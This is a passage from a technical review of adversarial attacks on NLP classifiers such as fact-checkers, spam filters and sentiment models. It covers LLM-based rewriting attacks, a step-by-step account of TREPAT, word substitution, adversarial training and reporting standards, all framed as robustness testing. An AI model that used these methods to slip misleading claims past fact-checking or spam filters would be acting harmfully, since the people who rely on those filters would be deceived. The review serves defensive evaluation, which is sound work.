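In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attack fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence and then decide whether a claim is true. They limit the attack to ten queries per text. One language model rewrites the claim, and another improves the first model's instructions after each failure. A rewrite counts only if it passes automatic checks that it is readable, is similar to the original and keeps the claim's central assertion.

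The rewriting attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three systems based on modern language models, and on 97% against an older system. Word- and character-level attacks reached at most 3.9% on the modern systems. That comparison favours the rewriting attack, because the other attacks need probabilities that the fact-checkers don't provide. Bethany and colleagues had to run those attacks on substitute models and transfer the results.

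The rewriting attack still reached 15% to 36% without using feedback to repeatedly improve its instructions, so most of its success came from rewriting whole sentences. Feedback helped most against the hardest target. The claims had only one or two sentences, so the experiments don't show how the attack would perform on an article.

Another way to save queries is to learn the target's weaknesses in advance. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a BERT-based model to suggest replacement words, rewarding it when the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Against BERT classifiers for textual entailment, the attack needed 13 to 16 queries per example and reduced accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, compared with 2.1% to 5.7% for an untrained version. The query counts exclude the queries used for training.

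RL-ATTACK replaces words in short sentences and doesn't generate paragraphs. It tests the influence of each word or word piece before replacing any, which could take hundreds of queries on a long document. The attack has no grammar check, and in these experiments the training reward gave no weight to similarity of meaning. In one example, it changed the full stop at the end of a sentence to the letter "g".

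### Rewriting an article in fragments

TREPAT, which combines rewriting with small edits, has been tested on full articles. It needs the classifier's confidence as well as its predicted label. It works as follows.

1. Split the text into sentences, and split longer sentences at punctuation marks if the pieces have at least 60 characters.
2. Ask a language model for five new versions of each fragment.
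3. Compare each version with the original and break the differences into separate changes.
4. Apply one change at a time and submit the result. Keep the five versions of the text that lower the classifier's confidence most, then add further changes to them.
5. Stop when the label changes. If no changes are left, ask the language model to rewrite the best version so far.

In one example, the language model rewrote "rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT treats this as three changes and can try each alone or in combination, which keeps more of the original text than using the whole rewrite would. The simple version of TREPAT uses the language model's rewrites whole.

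Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text. The table shows how often each attack changed the label, averaged over the four BODEGA classifiers.

| Attack | Sentences (24 words) | Claims (41 words) | Threads (320 words) | Articles (709 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 39.8% | 32.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| BERT-ATTACK, random word order | 40.1% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| TREPAT, full | 45.4% | 42.3% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
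| TREPAT, simple | 70.0% | 63.7% | 22.4% | 29.8% |

Every attack had a lower success rate on articles than on sentences, but BERT-ATTACK had done better on articles when it had no query limit. The query budget therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than length. If an article has 35 fragments and each rewrite contains about five changes, one rewrite per fragment gives 175 changes. With 50 queries, an attack can test fewer than a third of these changes one at a time, without trying any combinations.

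The simple version succeeds more often because it changes more at once. On single sentences, its successful rewrites lost much of the meaning, with an average semantic similarity of about 0.49, compared with 0.73 for the full version. On articles, the scores were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94, because most of the text stayed the same.

The semantic scores for long texts call for some caution. BODEGA measures similarity sentence by sentence and averages the results. The random-order version of BERT-ATTACK left more than 99% of an article's characters unchanged, but its semantic score was only about 0.67. Changing so few characters can't have damaged a third of the article, so something else must have lowered the score, perhaps how the program splits or matches sentences.

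Two linguists compared TREPAT's results with those of the strongest competing attack. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better in 64% of propaganda sentences and 75% of articles, and that its language was more natural in 53% and 59%. The sample contained only 44 articles, so the lead in naturalness could be due to chance. The linguists also didn't judge whether the original label still applied, so the attack's validity is unknown.

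TREPAT's most common visible fault is repetition. It turned a claim about a 1986 film into one about "an american 1986 american movie", and it put "their sincerely-held belief beliefs" in a news article. Language models also tend to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT's filters remove most of these euphemisms, which leaves fewer usable changes for texts on sensitive subjects.

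The choice of prompt made a modest difference. Asking for a less formal style worked best for news and encyclopedia text, while a more formal style worked best for Twitter threads. Larger language models were not consistently better. On articles, the best of the six models tested had the fewest parameters, one billion. This fits the idea that the query budget limits these attacks more than writing quality does.

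### What current language models change

Przybyła and colleagues split their texts partly because language models often left out important information when rephrasing long sentences. Their models date from 2024 and had one to nine billion parameters, so this is not a general limit. Today's large chat models routinely write documents of several thousand words that stay on topic. The old limit of 10 to 30 words came from particular generators and training methods.

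Rewriting a document is a stricter test than writing one, because the rewrite has to keep the original's content. A model that preserves the meaning of each sentence 99% of the time, independently of the others, would preserve all 35 sentences of an article about 70% of the time, but all 250 sentences of a 5,000-word report only about 8% of the time. Even one error can make the rewrite invalid if the label depends on the detail that changed.

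None of the attacks above uses a large current model to rewrite a complete article. A tester who tries this should compare the two versions sentence by sentence, because omissions and additions are easy to miss in fluent text. Longer articles need not take more classifier queries, since each rewritten article takes one. But the language model must regenerate the whole article for every attempt, and it becomes harder to tell which change misled the classifier.

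### Choosing a method

The query ranges in the table are rough. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, TREPAT outperformed the word-substitution attacks with budgets of 10 to 100 queries, but one of those attacks overtook it at 250. The rows marked "untested" are inferred from how the methods work rather than from direct experiments.

| Text | Access to the classifier | Queries per text | Method to try first | What to check |
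|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | Label only | About 10 | Rewriting by a language model with feedback | Softened or missing content |
| Paragraph | Label only, with a classifier the tester runs | Thousands | Latent-space search on one sentence, then put it back (untested) | References and repetition at the joins |
| Paragraph | Parameters and gradients | Hundreds or more | Shifting one sentence's vector in a hierarchical model (untested) | Whether the other sentences still agree |
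| Article | Confidence scores | 10 to 100 | TREPAT | Repetition and changed facts |
| Article | Confidence scores | 250 or more | Word substitution, with TREPAT for comparison | Damaged sentences |
| Article | Label only | 10 to 100 | Language-model rewrites of random sentences that the classifier reads (untested) | The correct label and the joins |

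## Measuring and improving a classifier with generated sentences

Testers can use generated adversarial sentences to compare classifiers, or add them to the training data to make a classifier more robust.

### Latent distance as a robustness score

For each original sentence, the latent-space search returns Δz, the distance between the sentence's latent vector and that of the nearest misclassified neighbour found. Averaging Δz over many sentences gives each classifier a single score. Calculating the score doesn't require correct labels, because the search only checks whether the prediction changes.

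Zhao and colleagues computed it for three entailment classifiers on 1,260 sentences and two handwritten-digit classifiers on 100 images. They also counted how often each classifier had the largest distance for the same input.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average Δz | Largest Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Average of word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% of inputs |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
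| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet, a convolutional network | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |

In both tasks, the more accurate classifiers had larger distances. Zhao and colleagues then trained 80 classifiers on digits, with different layer sizes, regularization and amounts of training data, and again found a strong correlation between accuracy and distance. They conclude that the method can evaluate classifiers without labelled data.

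For text, this conclusion depends on three classifiers. Even if distance were unrelated to accuracy, three classifiers would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six. The 1,260 sentences are good evidence that this TreeLSTM is harder to mislead than the other two, but not that accurate text classifiers are harder to mislead in general.

Scores can also be compared only when they come from the same generator. Multiplying all of a generator's noise vectors by ten, and adjusting its first layer to match, would make every distance ten times larger without changing any sentence. The random forest's score of 1.24 therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than the TreeLSTM. The comparison also requires the same inverter and number of samples, since a search that draws more samples tends to find closer adversaries.

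A more basic problem is that Δz measures how hard it is to change a prediction, not whether the change is wrong. A classifier that called every pair of sentences "neutral" would never change its label, so its distance would be infinite. A perfect classifier would have a finite distance, because a large enough shift changes the correct label. Beyond that point, a larger distance means the classifier has missed a real change in the sentence. Without labels, the tester can't tell whether a large distance reflects useful stability or insensitivity.

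Accuracy can also rise while robustness falls. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), first training a BERT classifier on another dataset raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%. The classifier became less robust to A2T, a word-substitution attack whose success rate rose from 25.4% to 33.0%, but slightly more robust to TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 66.7% to 64.1%.

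The score is most useful for comparing versions of a classifier on the same task. The tester should start from sentences that every version labels correctly, use the same generator and search settings, and have people check the results. Comparing sentence by sentence is more informative than comparing averages alone. The TreeLSTM's average distance was nearly twice the LSTM's, but for about a third of the sentences one of the weaker classifiers had the largest distance. If a search finds no adversary, the tester should record the distance as greater than the search limit, because leaving the sentence out would remove the cases where the classifier was most stable.

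### Training on generated sentences

Ren and colleagues added 4,000 texts written from scratch by their generator to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and kept another 1,000 for testing. For IMDB, they added 8,000 and kept 2,000. Accuracy on the generated test texts rose from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy on the original test reviews remained stable. They conclude that this training makes a classifier more robust without making it less effective.

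But the training and test texts came from the same generator, so the classifier may have learned to recognize that generator's style. There were only two classes, and every test text had misled the old classifier, so the intended label was always the opposite of the old prediction. A classifier that reversed the old prediction whenever it detected generated text would score 100% on these texts and do as well as before on real reviews. It could still fail on adversarial sentences from other sources.

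The validity figures suggest something like this happened. People gave the intended label to about 75% of the generated Rotten Tomatoes texts. If that figure counts texts that failed to mislead the target as invalid, the share among the misleading texts could be as high as 83% (0.75 / 0.902). A classifier that agreed with people on every text would therefore score at most about 83%, so a score above 90% means the classifier also gave the intended label to some texts that people read the other way. The estimate is rough, because the validity check covered only 100 texts and the training experiment used several settings of the generator. But Ren and colleagues describe no step that removed wrongly labelled texts, so the classifier probably learned some wrong labels.

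They also compared equal numbers of texts written from scratch and rewrites of existing reviews. With a limited number of reviews to rewrite, the generator needed a higher weight on misleading the target to produce enough successful texts. Writing from scratch gave similar accuracy and more fluent text, but the test texts again came from the same generator.

The CAT-Gen study by Wang and colleagues has a better test because it also tests the retrained classifiers on other attacks. The table shows accuracy on the original test reviews and on successful attacks held out of training.

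| Added to the training data | Original reviews | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler texts | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| NL-adv texts | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| CAT-Gen texts | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

The first row is a control in which the classifier was retrained without any adversarial texts. All the attacks had misled the original classifier, but the retrained one labeled 84.7% of the TextFooler attacks correctly. Those attacks had mostly exploited chance features of one training run. Ren and colleagues measure their improvement from zero, so some of it may come from retraining alone.

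Adding CAT-Gen texts to the training data raised accuracy on CAT-Gen attacks from 49.3% to 92.5%. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on TextFooler attacks and rose by 0.5 points on NL-adv attacks, both within the sampling error for 1,000 texts. Wang and colleagues write that this training "maintains high accuracy on baseline attacks", but accuracy on those attacks was just as high without it. Training on TextFooler texts helped more against NL-adv than training on CAT-Gen texts did, probably because TextFooler and NL-adv both replace words with near-synonyms.

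### Tests against unseen attacks

The results in *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) also call for caution. The researchers trained five Bangla sentiment classifiers on machine-generated paraphrases, then attacked them with two word-substitution methods, TextFooler and BAE. TextFooler still succeeded on 33.5% of the texts and BAE on 56.2%. Training on texts translated into English and back gave nearly the same results, 32.0% and 54.8%. It is unclear how much either kind of training helped, because the study has no matching results for classifiers trained without it. The researchers also ran each experiment only once and did not have people check the labels.

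Their test is stricter in one respect, because they ran the attacks again on the retrained classifiers. Ren et al. and Wang et al. reused texts that had misled the old classifier, but a real attacker could retrain the generator and look for new weaknesses.

Studies of edited texts offer clearer evidence on how far protection extends. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on two kinds of character edit and tested it on seven others. On five similar kinds, its accuracy was within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full set. On messages with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, its accuracy was 79.7%, 19.8 points below the fully trained filter's.

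*Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares each retrained model with a control trained on the same number of extra texts without attacks. Training on one kind of inserted sentence protected the model almost as well against other kinds. Training on character noise reduced that attack's success by only 5.8 points, so training on a similar attack doesn't guarantee protection. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), standard training against gradient-guided changes did not reliably help against inserted content.

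One possible remedy is to train the attacker and the classifier together, so that the classifier is continually trained on new attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Iron Sharpens Iron* for a classifier that detects machine-generated text. Sixteen kinds of attack succeeded against it 5.53% of the time on average, compared with 6.20% against the best competing defence. Their attacker replaces individual tokens. Using a sentence generator instead would require updating the whole generator as the classifier changes.

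To find out whether generated sentences improve a classifier, a tester should retrain it twice, once with the generated texts and once with the same number of extra ordinary texts. The tester should then test both versions on ordinary texts, held-out output from the same generator, output from another generator, and texts altered by word substitution, and run new attacks against each version. An advantage that appears only on output from the original generator does not show that the classifier is more robust in general.

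### Transfer between classifiers

If an adversarial sentence also misleads a second classifier, the weakness may lie in the training data or the task, not just in one model. Song and colleagues tested this with NUTS, which searches for a phrase that misleads a classifier when placed before many texts. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Phrase tuned on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
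|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| LSTM trained on SST | LSTM trained on IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM trained on IMDB | LSTM trained on SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

Every phrase did some damage to the second classifier, but strong transfer in one direction did not predict strong transfer in the other. Phrases tuned on the LSTM mainly harmed BERT on negative reviews, while those tuned on BERT mainly harmed the LSTM on positive ones. Some of the damage might come from putting any phrase in front of a review, but the transfer comparison did not test untuned phrases, so it is unclear how much.

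In the CAT-Gen study, changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same classifier. An LSTM correctly labelled 51.5% of the CAT-Gen attacks, 85.6% of the TextFooler attacks and 80.5% of the NL-adv attacks, all close to the retrained convolutional network's figures in the earlier table. The shared training data and reviews whose sentiment really changed may each explain some of the remaining errors.

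Transfer also affects how a tester should compare classifiers. If all the sentences come from successful attacks on classifier A, A gets every one wrong by construction, and almost any classifier B will look more robust. It is fairer to attack A and B separately with the same budget, or to test both on sentences found by attacking a third classifier.

### Comparison with word substitution

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady compared three word-substitution attacks on short film reviews. One of them, GAversary, combines and mutates sets of word replacements until the label changes. These are the results against a convolutional network, GAversary's best case:

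| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | – | – |
| A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 |
| BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 |
| GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 |

A tester who used only A2T would think this classifier far more robust than would a tester who used only GAversary. The attacks can also rank classifiers differently. In the same tests, an LSTM was less accurate than the convolutional network under A2T (38.6%) but slightly more accurate under GAversary (7.0%). Results also depend on the task. GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy on news items only from 95.1% to 73.2%, although it used 218 queries per item.

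GAversary uses 92 queries, far fewer than the 700 or more that a latent-space search needs, and every change is easy to locate. But the reviews average only about 20 words, so changing 21.4% of them means changing roughly four words per review. One edit turned "some of the figures from the real-life story" into "some of the numerals". Singh and colleagues did not have people check the labels, so some of the drop to 5.8% may come from edits that changed a review's correct label.

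Word substitution mostly keeps the original sentence structure, so it may not reveal that a classifier handles "The food was not worth the price" correctly but fails on "For that price I expected better food". A generator can produce the second sentence, but it tends not to produce misspellings, lookalike letters or words outside its vocabulary. It also changes more of the sentence at once, which makes the cause of an error harder to find. Neither method estimates how often a classifier fails in normal use, because both search for failures. A tester who wants broad coverage should use both and report the results separately.

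### What a test report should state

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) stresses that a robustness evaluation has to cover meaning, fluency and the validity of the changes as well as changes of label. Ahmed and colleagues store a record for every attacked text, with both versions of the text, the predictions and confidences, the number of queries, and whether the attack succeeded. Adding the human labels to such a record would let other researchers recalculate the results under a different voting rule. The report itself should state at least the following:

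- **Target:** the classifier's version, training data and accuracy on ordinary texts, and whether the results come from one training run or several.
- **Access:** whether the attack used labels, confidence scores or gradients, both in the final attack and while training the generator.
- **Queries:** the limit per text and the average used, including failed attempts and queries made during training.
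- **Text length:** the lengths of the originals and of the generated texts, and how much of each the classifier reads.
- **Success:** the number of texts attempted, the number that misled the target, and whether the attack could make several attempts per text.
- **Validity:** the results of the human checks, for generated texts and unaltered controls.
- **Rejected outputs:** how many texts the tester discarded and why, with some examples.

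Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label on 300 of 500 correctly classified reviews. Readers then reject 90 of the 300 because the sentiment has changed and another 30 because the text makes no sense. That leaves 180 usable adversarial reviews, so the report should give both the 60% success rate before checking and the 36% rate after it.
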